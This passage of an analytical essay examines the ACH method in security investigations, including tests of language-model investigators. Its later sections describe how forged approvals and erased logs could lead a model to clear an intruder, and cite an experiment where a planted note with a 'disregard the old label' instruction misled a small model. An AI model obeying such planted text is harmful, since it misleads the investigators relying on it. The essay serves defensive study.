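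The weights they used, modelled on a common ACH software tool, also limit how far an analyst can discount a suspicious record. A highly relevant item rated −2 lowers a hypothesis's score by 4 points if the item's credibility is high, and still by 2 if it is low. In the tampered version of the running example, the approval counts against intrusion and the archive counts against the benign hypothesis. If the investigator rates both as highly relevant, but the archive's credibility as high and the approval's as low, the hypotheses tie, each losing 2 points. The weights in the tribe experiment also produce a tie, with each hypothesis losing 1.4 points. An investigator who strongly suspected the approval could therefore use the credibility ratings as intended and still not return intrusion to first place.

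Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment they ran with Irwin, in which ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated items as if they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency. An investigator who behaved the same way might count a forged approval twice if it also appeared in a report copied from the register.

### Confirmation bias and the layout of the matrix

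The clearest positive result for ACH comes from an early experiment. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, gave participants evidence in stages, so that they could form an opinion before seeing evidence that challenged it. According to Dhami and colleagues' summary, ACH reduced confirmation bias in people with no experience of analysis but not in experienced analysts, who had less bias to begin with. The method didn't seem to make either group more willing to switch hypotheses. The experiment had only 24 participants, which was too small a sample to settle the question.

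*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger test in which 191 law students investigated a suspect. Students trained in ACH and students who had only read about cognitive bias both preferred questions that might clear the suspect. The groups did not differ in how likely they thought the suspect was to be guilty. Only about a third of the ACH students said they had used the matrix.

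The 2024 paper's first experiment tested the layout of the matrix rather than the whole method. The researchers gave 161 university students and staff two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence already rated as consistent or inconsistent. Some participants saw an ordinary ACH matrix, some saw a matrix with the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns, and others read the same information as text. Participants who counted only the supporting evidence would favor hypothesis A, while those who counted only the contradicting evidence, or counted both kinds, would favor B.

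Overall, 56.5 percent chose A. People who saw the turned matrix were significantly more likely to choose B than A, but those who saw Heuer's layout had no significant preference. This suggests that his layout does little to stop people from relying on supporting evidence. The experiment couldn't show whether the turned matrix encouraged people to follow the disconfirmation rule or to weigh evidence for and against each hypothesis, because both strategies led to B.

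The second experiment used 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets and could distinguish between those strategies. The researchers gave them ready-made matrices but did not train them in ACH for the experiment. They then checked whether participants changed their answers when the credibility of the evidence changed:

| Strategy | Share of participants | Share of these who responded to credibility |
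|---|---|---|
| Weighed both support and contradictions | 66% | 98% |
| Relied on support | 19% | 73% |
| Relied on contradictions | 15% | 33% |

Most participants did not have the bias that ACH is supposed to correct. The people who came closest to following its scoring rule were the least likely to respond to the credibility of evidence, which would be a serious weakness if somebody had planted a contradiction. But there were only nine of them, and they chose this strategy themselves. People who learn the rule in a course may behave differently, especially if the course also teaches them to question their sources.

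### Recalibration and averaging

Mandel and colleagues also tried to improve the tribe analysts' answers with statistics. They first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 percent, changing them as little as possible. For example, answers of 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent add up to 120 percent, so the researchers would subtract 5 points from each. The adjustment cut the average error by 35 percent, from 0.23 to 0.15, and almost eliminated the difference between the ACH and comparison groups.

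Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error by 61 percent, to 0.09. Averaging just three analysts' answers achieved most of this reduction. ACH produced no improvement on this task.

The size of the gain is a little misleading, because averaging also greatly reduces the error of random answers. The average of many random answers approaches 25 percent for every tribe, which had an error of 0.135 in the earlier calculation. The adjusted individual answers, with an error of 0.15, were no better. The analysts' average had a smaller error and also ranked the tribes more accurately, which averaging random answers could not do. The analysts therefore had some useful knowledge that individual mistakes had obscured.

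Averaging corrects mistakes that differ from person to person. If three investigators all rely on the same forged approval, they will probably make the same mistake, and the average of their judgments will still contain it.

### How well do the defenders' replies hold up?

Half a day of training may be too short, and more practice might make analysts more consistent and so more accurate. Of the five tribe analysts who applied their rating rule consistently, four chose the correct tribe, compared with nine of the 29 who applied it inconsistently. These figures give the idea some support, but they combine both groups, and five people are too few to show much.

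Dhami and colleagues cite a report that army intelligence officers resisted using ACH despite training and repeated instructions. They also point out that the British defence handbook departs from Heuer's disconfirmation rule. It tells analysts to score how likely each item of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true, then add up the scores. Evidence that fits a hypothesis well therefore earns it points, and an analyst could follow the handbook without using Heuer's rule.

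Defenders can also object that real intelligence problems don't come with a complete list of hypotheses and exact percentages. Both research teams accept that the tribe problem was artificial, but see no reason why ACH should do better on harder problems when it didn't help on an easy one. That answer is only partly convincing, because Heuer wanted ACH to help analysts think of explanations they would otherwise miss, and an experiment that supplies all the hypotheses can't test this. The experiments did test how well analysts combine evidence about hypotheses they already have, and ACH showed no benefit there.

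Heuer also recommended working with colleagues, but most of these experiments tested people working alone. In one exception, nine groups of three students used a collaborative version of ACH. Confirmation bias appeared in all nine groups and was stronger when members started with similar beliefs. Every group used ACH, so the experiment can't show whether groups would have done better or worse without it. The claim that ACH works better in groups remains largely untested.

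The last reply is that a matrix leaves an audit trail that shows a supervisor how an analyst reached a conclusion. This would be valuable even if ACH made nobody more accurate. In the running example, a reviewer could see from the matrix that the verdict depends on the approval. But the nine ACH analysts whose conclusions didn't match their matrices left misleading trails. None of these experiments tested whether reviewers find mistakes more easily with a matrix than with ordinary notes, so this benefit is plausible but unproven.

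### The missing adversary

None of these experiments included evidence planted by an adversary who knew the scoring rule. The tribe analysts could assume that everything they read was true. The graffiti informants might have been wrong, but participants could see from the grades which ones were weak and could assume that the informants had not spoken to each other. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers supplied the credibility ratings. A forged approval in a trusted register would come with no warning that it was unreliable.

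The results therefore can't show how often planting and erasing records would fool an investigator. They also can't show whether ACH users would be easier to fool than other people, because none of these studies compared the two groups under such an attack. If ACH doesn't improve accuracy with genuine evidence in an experiment, that gives no reason to expect it to protect against forged evidence, but it could still make people easier or harder to fool.

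Most people's habit of counting supporting evidence might offer some protection, since the full tally turned the false ranking in the constructed case into a tie. An intruder who planned around the official rule could therefore misjudge an investigator who didn't follow it. This protection would disappear if software calculated the inconsistency score and the investigator simply accepted the ranking.

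Heuer's sixth step might help too, since it directs analysts' attention to the approval. In the tribe experiment, 15 of the 25 ACH analysts carried out that check, compared with one analyst in the other group, which is an advantage for the method. But the other ten ACH analysts skipped it, even though it was on their instruction sheet. The check also only required analysts to consider what would happen if an item were wrong, not to find out whether a convincing record was a forgery.

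## How do language-model investigators weigh hypotheses, and do false records mislead them?

A language-model investigator uses a language model to gather security records, weigh explanations for them and propose a verdict. In tests from 2026, such systems missed much of an attack when records were missing, and one model repeated a false statement that researchers had left in the evidence. The researchers did not test whether planting one record and erasing another would lead a model using ACH to clear the intruder, so that attack remains a prediction from ACH's scoring rule.

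### From records to a verdict

Suppose the investigator in the running example is a language model that can search the company's logs and approval register and has been told to use ACH. It first has to collect evidence. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues built an agent that does this in a loop (*Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, 2026). The model plans a step and writes a command, a program runs the command, and the model summarises the output before planning the next step. Their agent doesn't use ACH, but one that did could fill its matrix using the same loop.

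A planted record can only do harm if the model opens it. When Breitinger and colleagues put misleading notes on disk images, some attempts failed because the model never read the note. The false approval is easier to find, since an investigation of unexplained administrator activity would normally check the register. Jajodia and colleagues list "shallow investigation" among the main reasons models fail, meaning that they rely on obvious keywords and don't try other routes to an answer. The false approval might therefore also end the search early, because "approved" is a very obvious keyword.

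Erasing the transfer record can remove more than one row of evidence. If nothing else shows that data went to an unknown host, the model has no reason to look up who rents that host, when they rented it or whether other machines have contacted it.

Next, the model turns the raw output into a list of evidence. Jajodia and colleagues' agent splits very long output into segments and carries a running summary from one to the next. Without these summaries, GPT-4o exceeded its input limit on 11 of 25 incidents. GPT-5, which can take in much more text at once, never did. It answered 88 percent of the network questions correctly with summaries and 82 percent without, but did slightly better on malware without them.

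Summaries are a particular problem when someone has tampered with the records. "The register contains an approval for this job" is an accurate summary of the planted entry, but it leaves out which account filed the approval and when, the details an investigator would need to suspect a forgery.

The model also has to propose the hypotheses, and what it has already read can influence which ones it proposes and how it words them. After finding the approval, it might write the benign hypothesis as "an engineer carried out an approved backup", which is certain to fit the approval because it already includes it. If the evidence shows no transfer, the model might never propose data theft. Jajodia and colleagues reworded a question they gave their models for a similar reason. The original, "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?", assumed that a scan had taken place, so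 they asked instead whether there was any evidence of port scanning.

If the model takes the approval entry at face value, it will rate it −2 under intrusion in the matrix. The erased transfer gets no rating unless the model adds a row for its absence. If the other ratings match those in the constructed case, the benign hypothesis then ranks first in the tally.

Finally, the model writes a verdict, such as "authorised activity, approval on file", which a person may review. Breitinger and colleagues point to automation bias, the tendency to check an automated result less carefully than one's own work. They counted an error in the model's answer as a successful attack unless the answer included a warning specific enough to lead the examiner to the problem. They didn't test how examiners would respond.

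### When a query finds nothing

When a model searches for an erased record, it usually gets an empty result. It gets the same result if the company deleted the record on schedule, or if it searched for the wrong account name or time zone. Some tools also return an empty list when the search fails. The model can easily write "no data left the network" in any of these cases, although only a complete search of a complete log would justify that conclusion.

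Models make such mistakes fairly often. Jajodia and colleagues found wrong commands among the top three causes of failure for nearly every model they tested, including the two best. Breitinger and colleagues describe runs in which a model made up the parameters for a search. The server returned everything it had instead of an error, which buried the relevant results. These runs show that a model can continue without detecting that its search has failed, although here the search returned too much rather than nothing.

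A short calculation shows how much an empty result should count. Assume, to keep it simple, that an intrusion always includes a transfer to an unknown host and that a benign job never does. Let e be the probability that the intruder erased the record, and f the probability that the query misses a record that is still there. Under the benign hypothesis the result is certain to be empty. Under intrusion, it is empty unless the record survived and the query found it, so the likelihood ratio of intrusion to benign is

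LR = 1 − (1 − e)(1 − f)

With some invented values, it looks like this:

| Chance the intruder erased the record | Chance the query misses it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 5% | 0.62 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.72 |

An empty result cuts the odds of intrusion to a twentieth in the first row, where a strong minus would be reasonable, but reduces them by only about a quarter in the last row. A model that marks both results "inconsistent with intrusion" treats them as equally strong evidence. To weigh them correctly, it would need to estimate how reliable its searches are and what the intruder could erase.

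### When code adds up the score

Once the cells contain ratings, a few lines of code can calculate the inconsistency score. Unlike some analysts in the tribe experiment, a program won't draw a conclusion that contradicts the matrix.

But it also turns what Heuer called a rough ranking into a fixed rule. Unlike most of those analysts, it never counts supporting evidence. If the model then writes up whichever hypothesis ranks first, nobody makes the judgment Heuer left to the analyst.

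Code can also hide a tie. A person who sees two hypotheses tied at 1 knows that the matrix hasn't settled the question. But Python's `min` function returns the first of any tied items, so a program that doesn't check for ties would report a winner that depended on the order of the columns.

A designer could instead show the model the scores and let it reach a different conclusion, as Heuer let analysts do, but a good forgery gives the model no reason to depart from the scores.

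### Do people give ACH to models?

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents HypoArena, a benchmark that tests whether models can suggest good explanations before anyone has reached a conclusion. The researchers took 988 documents, including accident investigations and public reports on computer failures, removed the conclusions, and asked 15 models for hypotheses and the evidence behind them.

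In the baseline mode, each model answered in a single pass. In the agent mode, it could choose from 12 techniques, most of them borrowed from intelligence analysis, and apply several in sequence. In the listed description of one technique, ACH, the model fills in a matrix with Heuer's three marks (C, I and N/A) and ranks the hypotheses by inconsistency score, so it is instructed to use the disconfirmation rule. The description doesn't include Heuer's search for linchpins or his questions about manipulation, though the full instructions could still cover them.

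On a scale with only one kind of "inconsistent", the tampered matrix in the running example has one mark against intrusion, for the approval, and one against the benign hypothesis, for the archive. The two hypotheses tie because the approval can no longer count double. But if the model also misreads the empty search and marks "no transfer found" as inconsistent with intrusion, the benign hypothesis wins, with one mark against it to intrusion's two.

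Zhong and colleagues scored the answers by having another language model compare them in pairs, then turned the results into ratings, much as chess federations do. The ratings ran from about 1308 to 1652. These are some of the changes when models could use the techniques:

| Model | Baseline rating | Rating with techniques | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1308 | 1396 | +88 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1435 | 1461 | +27 |
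| GPT-5.4 | 1623 | 1629 | +6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1537 | 1493 | −44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1643 | 1586 | −58 |

Nine of the 15 models improved and six got worse, and the average change was almost zero. On the reports of computer failures, the part of the benchmark closest to security work, ten improved and the average gain was 13 points. This gain is small compared with the gap of more than 340 points between the best and worst entries overall.

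These figures cover the whole set of techniques, so they don't show what ACH contributed. A model might have chosen ACH and benefited from it while something else made its answers worse. Zhong and colleagues noticed one way the techniques could backfire. In several of the runs they inspected, the model worked out a range of explanations and then dropped most of them from its final answer. In an intrusion case, one of the dropped explanations might be that an unauthorised party was responsible and altered the records.

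The scoring might also discourage that explanation. Zhong and colleagues told the judging model to treat anything named in an answer but absent from the case material as speculation. If tampering left no visible sign, the judge could treat a hypothesis about altered records as speculation too. The benchmark also rewards hypotheses that are well grounded and worth investigating, and such a hypothesis need not be true. Human experts largely agreed with the judge's rankings, but they were assessing the same qualities.

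HypoArena therefore shows that researchers have used ACH, but it is weaker evidence that security products do. Jajodia and colleagues say that vendors have begun exploring language models for incident analysis, but that doesn't establish how those products choose between explanations. Even a vendor's claim that its product weighs competing hypotheses wouldn't show that it uses Heuer's rule, since a system can also compare hypotheses by counting supporting evidence, estimating probabilities or having the model pick one.

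### How accurate are models when the records are genuine?

A model that often misreads genuine evidence can reach the wrong verdict without any help from an intruder. Jajodia and colleagues provide a baseline. They collected 25 incidents from training sites for security analysts, with 229 questions such as which address scanned the network or how the malware got in. All of the evidence was intact. They tested 11 models, including these:

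| Model | Incidents with every answer right | Average share of answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 8 of 25 | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 5 of 25 | 81% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 of 25 | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 3 of 25 | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 25 | 7% |

The top two models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, but the gap between the two columns is more likely to persist. If Claude 4.5 Sonnet's mistakes had been spread evenly over the questions, with about nine questions per incident, it would have solved roughly four incidents completely. It solved eight, so its mistakes were concentrated in the others. Some incidents were harder, but Jajodia and colleagues also found that both top models failed most often because one missed answer spoiled the ones that depended on it. For example, a model that fails to extract a malicious file can't answer any questions about the file.

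An erased record could cause the same chain of failures, since the later questions don't depend on why the model missed the first answer. This is an inference from how the failures spread, because Jajodia and colleagues didn't remove any records.

When the top two models failed, they usually answered wrongly rather than giving up. GPT-5 answered about 15 percent of the questions wrongly and abandoned fewer than 1 percent. Its wrong answers looked as confident as its right ones, so a reviewer couldn't use the model's tone to decide which rows of a matrix to check.

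Stronger models were also better at finding diagnostic evidence. To identify a machine scanning the network, weaker models picked the address that had sent the most traffic. Stronger ones looked for an address that had tried many ports, which is much harder to explain in other ways. If this skill carries over to ACH, a better model would be more likely to recognise the transfer as important when the record of it is there. It might also recognise the approval as important and give it a large minus under intrusion.

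The scores warrant caution. The training sites' solutions are public, so the models may have been trained on them. Jajodia and colleagues reworded the questions to reduce this problem and tried newer exercises, on which GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 questions correctly. They ran two of the older models three times on each incident. Those models didn't always use the same commands for similar questions, and a single wrong command could change the final result.

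The main limitation for the running example is that all 25 incidents were real attacks. A model could do well on them and still be poor at telling an attack from innocent work. Jajodia and colleagues separately tested this ability in four models, using 135 network alerts, 80 of them false alarms, and report strong results. Each alert came with a recording of the traffic, and again nobody had tampered with it.

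### What happens when records are missing or altered?

Zhao and colleagues tested their system, HunterAgent, on tampered evidence. They took recordings of staged attacks from three public collections and removed or altered records in four ways, each based on the habits of a known hacking group. They also had two teams carry out 40 attacks on a test network of 28 machines and tamper with the evidence as they went. A recorder outside the machines captured the true sequence of events.

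In the main test, about 30 percent of the targeted records were missing. Each system received two points in an attack, such as a compromised web server and a suspicious outgoing connection, and had to reconstruct what happened between them. For the 40 staged attacks, the results were:

| System | Claimed links that were real | Real links found | Reconstructions with an impossible step |
|---|---|---|---|
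| GPT-4o alone | 12% | 35% | 92% |
| GPT-4o with search tools | 46% | 78% | 62% |
| HunterAgent, with the model checking its own suggestions | 65% | 76% | 29% |
| HunterAgent, with its rule-based checker | 91% | 83% | 6% |

GPT-4o with search tools found most of the attack, but more than half of the links it claimed were false. It had access to the same information as HunterAgent's checker, so the difference in their results came from how the two systems used the evidence. In one case, the attacker had broken into a web server, hidden code inside another program and emptied the security log. GPT-4o filled the gap by claiming that the web server had inserted the code directly, which the operating system wouldn't allow. HunterAgent proposed an intermediate step and found a surviving record of it.

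A common way to combine the two measures of accuracy is the F1 score, where P is the share of claimed links that were real and R is the share of real links found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Averaged over all four collections, HunterAgent scored 86.1, which was 26.7 points higher than GPT-4o with search tools.

The table shows how the systems performed on damaged evidence, but not how much of the trouble the damage caused. Zhao and colleagues didn't report results for GPT-4o with the same records intact, and it might have invented links anyway. They did run two older rule-based programs both ways on the public collections. Those programs found between 71 and 82 percent of the links with complete records, and between 20 and 39 percent with tampering. A language model may do better or worse, since it can guess at missing information where those programs stop.

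Zhao and colleagues tested HunterAgent on one public collection with varying amounts of evidence missing. It found 88 percent of the real links when a tenth of the records were missing, and 27 percent when seven-tenths were. Most of the links it reported were correct in both cases (93 and 84 percent, respectively). With seven-tenths missing, it stopped and reported insufficient evidence in 96 percent of investigations.

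GPT-4o's errors in this test made the attack story longer, the opposite of what the intruder in the running example wants. But the task started from the premise that there had been an attack. A model that has to decide whether there was an attack might fill the same gap with an innocent story, such as an engineer finishing a backup.

### Planting and erasing together

Zhao and colleagues also came close to the two-part attack. On the same public collection, with 30 percent of the records already missing, they planted false network records to support connections that had never happened. Separately, they dropped another 30 percent of one kind of record about programs starting. Then they did both:

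| Extra tampering | Claimed links that were real | Real links found | Reconstructions with an impossible step | Stopped for lack of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 82% | 7% | 15% |
| Planted records | 82% | 80% | 15% | 17% |
| Dropped records | 85% | 66% | 11% | 41% |
| Both | 76% | 60% | 18% | 49% |

Planting false records mainly made HunterAgent claim more false links, while dropping records mainly made it miss real ones. The F1 score fell by 4.7 points with planting, 11.8 with dropping and 18.4 with both, slightly more than the two separate drops combined. Even a strict checker accepted some of the planted records, because it checks for a matching record and a good forgery provides one.

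These results support the general idea that the effects of the two kinds of tampering add up, but they are weaker evidence about ACH. HunterAgent doesn't rank hypotheses, and its false records added connections to an attack already known to have happened, without making it look authorised. Zhao and colleagues also tested this combination only on their own system, which has a checker that ordinary language-model investigators lack.

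Dropping records made HunterAgent stop much more often, because it keeps a running total of how much it has had to guess. An ACH inconsistency score can't reflect dropped records in this way, because a missing row in the matrix adds nothing to any total.

### Do models accept false statements?

The planted approval makes a false claim but doesn't tell the model to do anything, so software that looks for planted instructions won't detect it. Breitinger and colleagues give the example of DataSentinel, a detector that by design can't react to such a record.

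Their first experiment shows how such a claim might work. They prepared a disk image with two correctly labelled photographs of rhinoceroses and a text note made to look like a report from an automatic picture classifier. The note described the animals as triceratopses and included an instruction to disregard the old label. When they asked a small open model, Gemma 4 12B, whether any pictures in the case were classified as rhinos, it answered that there were none and cited the note.

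The model hadn't received the photographs, because its link to the forensic program returned only text. When Breitinger and colleagues gave it a tool for fetching images, the same model identified the contradiction between the note and the photographs. The tool made this difference for one of the two models they tested with it.

The experiment can't show whether the false claim would have been enough by itself, because the note also contained an instruction. It was a single run on a small model, and Breitinger and colleagues say their runs don't measure anything. Their other two experiments dealt with planted instructions. These can make a model act on the investigator's computer, and they need different defences. In their wider testing, larger models followed the planted notes less often.

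Breitinger and colleagues cite a cleaner test that suggests the opposite. In a 2026 study, Thornton labelled computer code with comments that somebody had already audited it. The comments didn't significantly change the verdicts of eight models reviewing the code for weaknesses. A false audit is much like a false approval, since each is a claim that someone responsible has already checked the matter.

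This is reassuring, but it probably doesn't transfer well to the running example. The reviewing models could read the code itself, and a false comment doesn't remove a weakness from it. An investigator can't tell whether a job was authorised by looking at the files it copied. A false approval in an approval register would also look less out of place than a record of an audit in a code comment.

The photograph experiment fits this explanation. Gemma repeated the false claim when it had only text, but rejected it when it was also given the pictures. The two experiments suggest that models are less likely to accept a false statement when they can check it against the thing it describes. This is a guess based on one study of code and a few runs with a small model. If it is right, the outcome in the running example would depend heavily on whether the model could read a record the intruder didn't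 control, such as the hosting provider's log.

### Why the attack is still a prediction

Once the matrix contains the ratings from the constructed case, the reversal follows from the formula, whether a person or a model entered them. The experiments do not establish whether a model would enter those ratings.

False records might not mislead a capable model. It could treat the approval as weaker evidence against a hypothesis, add an unprompted hypothesis that records were altered, or ignore the tally.

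But misread searches and careless summaries would make the intruder's job easier. Jajodia and colleagues recorded incorrect commands and shallow searches even when the evidence was intact, so an intruder wouldn't have to cause every error needed for the reversal.

The strongest evidence for the prediction supports its parts separately. Zhong and colleagues show that researchers have given models the scoring rule, and Zhao and colleagues show that planted and missing records together damage a reconstruction more than either does alone. Neither study measured how often a model rates a forged approval as strong evidence against an intrusion, and that rating accounts for most of the reversal.

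## Which changes to the procedure help, and what do they cost?

After the tampering, the investigator's matrix has four rows: the odd-hour login (E1), the archive of sensitive files (E2), the ordinary administration tool (E5) and the false approval (E6). The transfer record (E3) is gone. Intrusion scores 2 and the benign hypothesis scores 1, so the matrix wrongly favors the benign hypothesis. Changes to the procedure that take little effort can show that this result depends on the approval, or reduce the approval's influence, but they have the same effect when the approval is genuine. To tell a false approval from a genuine one, the investigator has to compare it with something the intruder couldn't change, which takes time in innocent cases too.

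### Removing one item at a time

Heuer told analysts to find out how far their conclusion depends on a few critical items, but he didn't give them a calculation for it. The simplest one is to delete each row in turn and add up the scores again:

| Item removed | Intrusion score | Benign score | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | Benign |
| E1: odd-hour login | 2 | 1 | Benign |
| E2: archive | 2 | 0 | Benign |
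| E5: administration tool | 2 | 1 | Benign |
| E6: approval | 0 | 1 | Intrusion |

The ranking changes only when the approval is removed, so the approval is the linchpin. A spreadsheet can run this test instantly, and the investigator doesn't have to suspect anyone first. This is an advantage over Heuer's questions about deception, which an analyst asks only if something already seems wrong.

The test only removes existing rows, so it can't restore E3. An investigator can partly make up for this by also adding rows. If a hypothetical transfer record goes into the matrix with its original ratings, the scores become 2 against 3 and intrusion leads. The verdict therefore depends on the transfer log being complete, though this is no evidence that a transfer took place. It is hard to know when to stop adding rows, because the margin is only one point and any imaginary item rated −2 under the benign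 hypothesis would reverse the verdict. It makes sense to add only records that an intrusion of this kind would normally leave and that the investigator looked for but didn't find.

An intruder can also defeat the test by planting more false records. With a second one worth −2 against intrusion, the scores are 4 against 1. Deleting either false record leaves 2 against 1, so the ranking doesn't change and neither record is a linchpin. Deleting rows in pairs would expose them, but a 30-row matrix has 435 pairs.

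Deleting everything from one source at a time is more practical. If both false records are in the approval register, removing the register leaves 0 against 1. If they are in different systems that the same stolen account can open, the investigator can delete everything that account could have written. This may also remove the archive, leaving a tie at zero. That result is uncomfortable but fair, because the investigator has no trustworthy evidence on which to close the case.

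In the tribe experiment, ACH training got more people to test their linchpins. It is unknown whether the test leads people or language models to a forgery, although a program that already adds up the scores could run it with almost no extra computation.

### Weighting records by how easily someone could forge them

If the approval has weight w₆ and the archive has weight w₂, intrusion scores 2w₆ and the benign hypothesis scores w₂. Intrusion therefore ranks first whenever

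w₆ < w₂ / 2

The approval's weight must be below 0.5 if the archive has full weight, as in the constructed case, and below 0.3 if the archive's weight is only 0.6.

Even if the intruder could have altered both the archive and the approval, there is good reason to discount the archive less. An intruder who wants the night's work to look innocent has a strong motive to invent an approval but none to invent an archive of sensitive files. Motive is a less reliable guide if somebody may be trying to frame the engineer.

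Choosing the weights is harder than applying them. Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger (2024), in *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction*, suggest scoring each source of records from 1 (little concern about tampering) to 3 (high concern) on seven factors: whether the user can see the source, whether the user has permission to change it, whether the machine has software that can edit it, whether there are signs that anyone used such software, whether the source is encrypted, what format it is in, and how regularly it is organised.

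One of their examples is a Windows computer that keeps several records of a USB device's connection. If the user is an administrator, a plain-text setup log scores 3 for visibility, permissions and editing software. The Windows event logs also score 3 for the first two, but only 1 for editing software, because the built-in Windows program can display or clear them but not edit single entries. If the two records give different times and there is no other evidence, an investigator should trust the event logs. On a company computer whose user is not an administrator, the setup log scores only 1 on all three factors.

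The stolen account in the running example belongs to an administrator, so the reassuring company scores don't apply. Vanini and colleagues recommend that once investigators find signs that a user gained extra privileges, they should treat files the user previously couldn't reach as reachable. How easily the register could be forged therefore depends on which hypothesis is true, and a single weight can't express that.

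The seven scores also don't produce a weight. Vanini and colleagues say that adding them up would be meaningless, because a 3 for visibility isn't equivalent to a 3 for permissions. Someone still has to decide whether the approval should get a weight of 0.4 or 0.6, and in this case that decision determines the ranking. Vanini and colleagues also consider three levels too coarse for investigations of highly capable attackers. Scoring is manual and slow enough that they would reserve it for critical records, such as those with conflicting timestamps. They illustrate the scheme with examples but did not test whether investigators who use it reach better verdicts.

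An intruder who can predict the weights also knows which records to forge. Suppose the company gives its approval register a weight of 0.4 and its contract system a weight of 0.9. A false approval in the register adds only 0.8 points against the intrusion hypothesis, less than the 1 point the archive adds against the benign hypothesis. But a false work order in the contract system, with the same −2 rating, would add 1.8 points and put the benign hypothesis back in first place. The weights still help if the contract system is harder to break into, but if the stolen account opens both, they only shift the forgery to the system whose records fewer people will question.

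Two forgeries in the weaker system would also work, since 0.8 + 0.8 is more than 1. The investigator could counter this by capping each source's total weight at that of a single item, but the cap would also discard genuine evidence when one log contains several separate facts.

The graffiti experiment, the nearest test of weighting, found no benefit, but it discounted weak sources only mildly, so it is little evidence about steeper discounts. Weighting also doesn't help when everyone rates an unreliable source as reliable. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* cites Curveball as a serious failure of credibility ratings in practice. This informant falsely claimed to have worked as a chemical engineer for an Iraqi biological weapons programme, and his claims were a significant part of the evidence behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

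### Putting tampering into the probabilities

An investigator using Heuer's numerical version can allow for tampering when estimating how probable each record is under each hypothesis. All the figures below are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works.

This example treats the odd-hour login and the administration tool as neutral, and the archive as three times as likely under intrusion as under the benign hypothesis. If nobody forged approvals, 80 percent of benign jobs like this one would have an approval, as would 2 percent of intrusions, perhaps because approved work happened to be going on that night. If nobody erased records, the search would find no transfer in 95 percent of benign cases and 10 percent of intrusions.

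Now suppose an intruder plants an approval 30 percent of the time and erases the transfer record half the time. Under intrusion, the probabilities become

P(approval) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.314

P(no transfer found) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

The probabilities under the benign hypothesis don't change, so the likelihood ratios are:

| Evidence | Ignoring tampering | Allowing for tampering |
|---|---|---|
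| Archive | 3 | 3 |
| Approval | 0.02 / 0.8 = 0.025 | 0.314 / 0.8 = 0.39 |
| No transfer found | 0.1 / 0.95 = 0.11 | 0.55 / 0.95 = 0.58 |
| All three multiplied | 0.008 | 0.68 |

What this does to the probability of intrusion depends on where the investigator starts:

| Probability of intrusion before the evidence | Ignoring tampering | Allowing for planting only | Allowing for erasing only | Allowing for both |
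|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 11% | 4% | 41% |
| 1% | 0.008% | 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.7% |

Allowing for both kinds of tampering multiplies the combined likelihood ratio of intrusion to the benign hypothesis by about 86. The ratio is still below 1, so the evidence slightly favours the benign hypothesis. The approval now supports that hypothesis much less strongly. It would become evidence of intrusion only if intruders planted approvals more than about 80 percent of the time, because approvals would then be more common in intrusions than in honest work.

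Multiplying the ratios assumes that the records are independent once we know which hypothesis is true. An intruder who plants an approval must then be no more likely than any other intruder to erase the transfer. That seems doubtful, since both take effort and a careful intruder may do both. If everyone who plants an approval also erases the transfer, with the overall rates still at 30 and 50 percent, the probability starting from even odds is 55 percent instead of 41, which reverses which hypothesis is more likely. If nobody does both, the probability is 14 percent.

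The 30 percent figure is also a weak point. An investigator can't look it up, because successful forgeries don't appear in statistics. At 5 percent instead, with independence restored, intrusion would end at 13 percent. The investigator should try several values and report the range.

This repair goes further than the other two because it accounts for the missing record and counts the archive as evidence of intrusion. Stech and Elsässer's ACH-CD and the subjective logic of Pope and colleagues also allow for this kind of doubt, and they require a similar amount of estimation. Curnett's *Implementing Bayesian Statistics from an Analysis of Competing Hypothesis Framework* analyzes the Allied landings of 1944 with a version that accounts for missing evidence. The probability of a landing in Normandy rises from 20 percent under standard ACH to 85 percent, and that of a landing at Pas de Calais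 falls from 77 percent to 5 percent. Like the Midway example, this one uses a famous deception whose outcome was already known, so it illustrates the method without testing it.

People find this kind of reasoning difficult. In *Deception in evidential reasoning*, Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado (2019) gave 180 members of the public a story about a suspect who might be a mob hitman. Two police inspectors, each right 95 percent of the time if honest, reported on him. There was a 10 percent chance that he was the hitman, and a 10 percent chance that both inspectors worked for the mob, in which case they knew the truth and always lied.

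When both inspectors cleared the suspect, the probability that they were corrupt should have fallen to about 1 percent, because corrupt inspectors would clear him only if he was guilty, and he probably wasn't. Only a tenth of the participants told that both had cleared him said the probability had fallen. When the inspectors contradicted each other, they couldn't both be lying, yet participants put the probability of corruption at 25 percent on average. When both inspectors accused the suspect, participants were much less suspicious of them than they should have been.

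Participants did better once a forensic expert and an eyewitness, both unconnected to the inspectors, gave reports. In the groups whose inspectors had agreed, 56 to 77 percent then judged correctly whether corruption had become more or less likely, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing. Their numerical estimates were often still wrong. Pilditch and colleagues advise investigators to expect large errors until independent evidence arrives. Security analysts may be better at this than the public, but an analyst who adjusts for tampering by instinct could easily adjust far too much in an ordinary case and too little in an unusual one.

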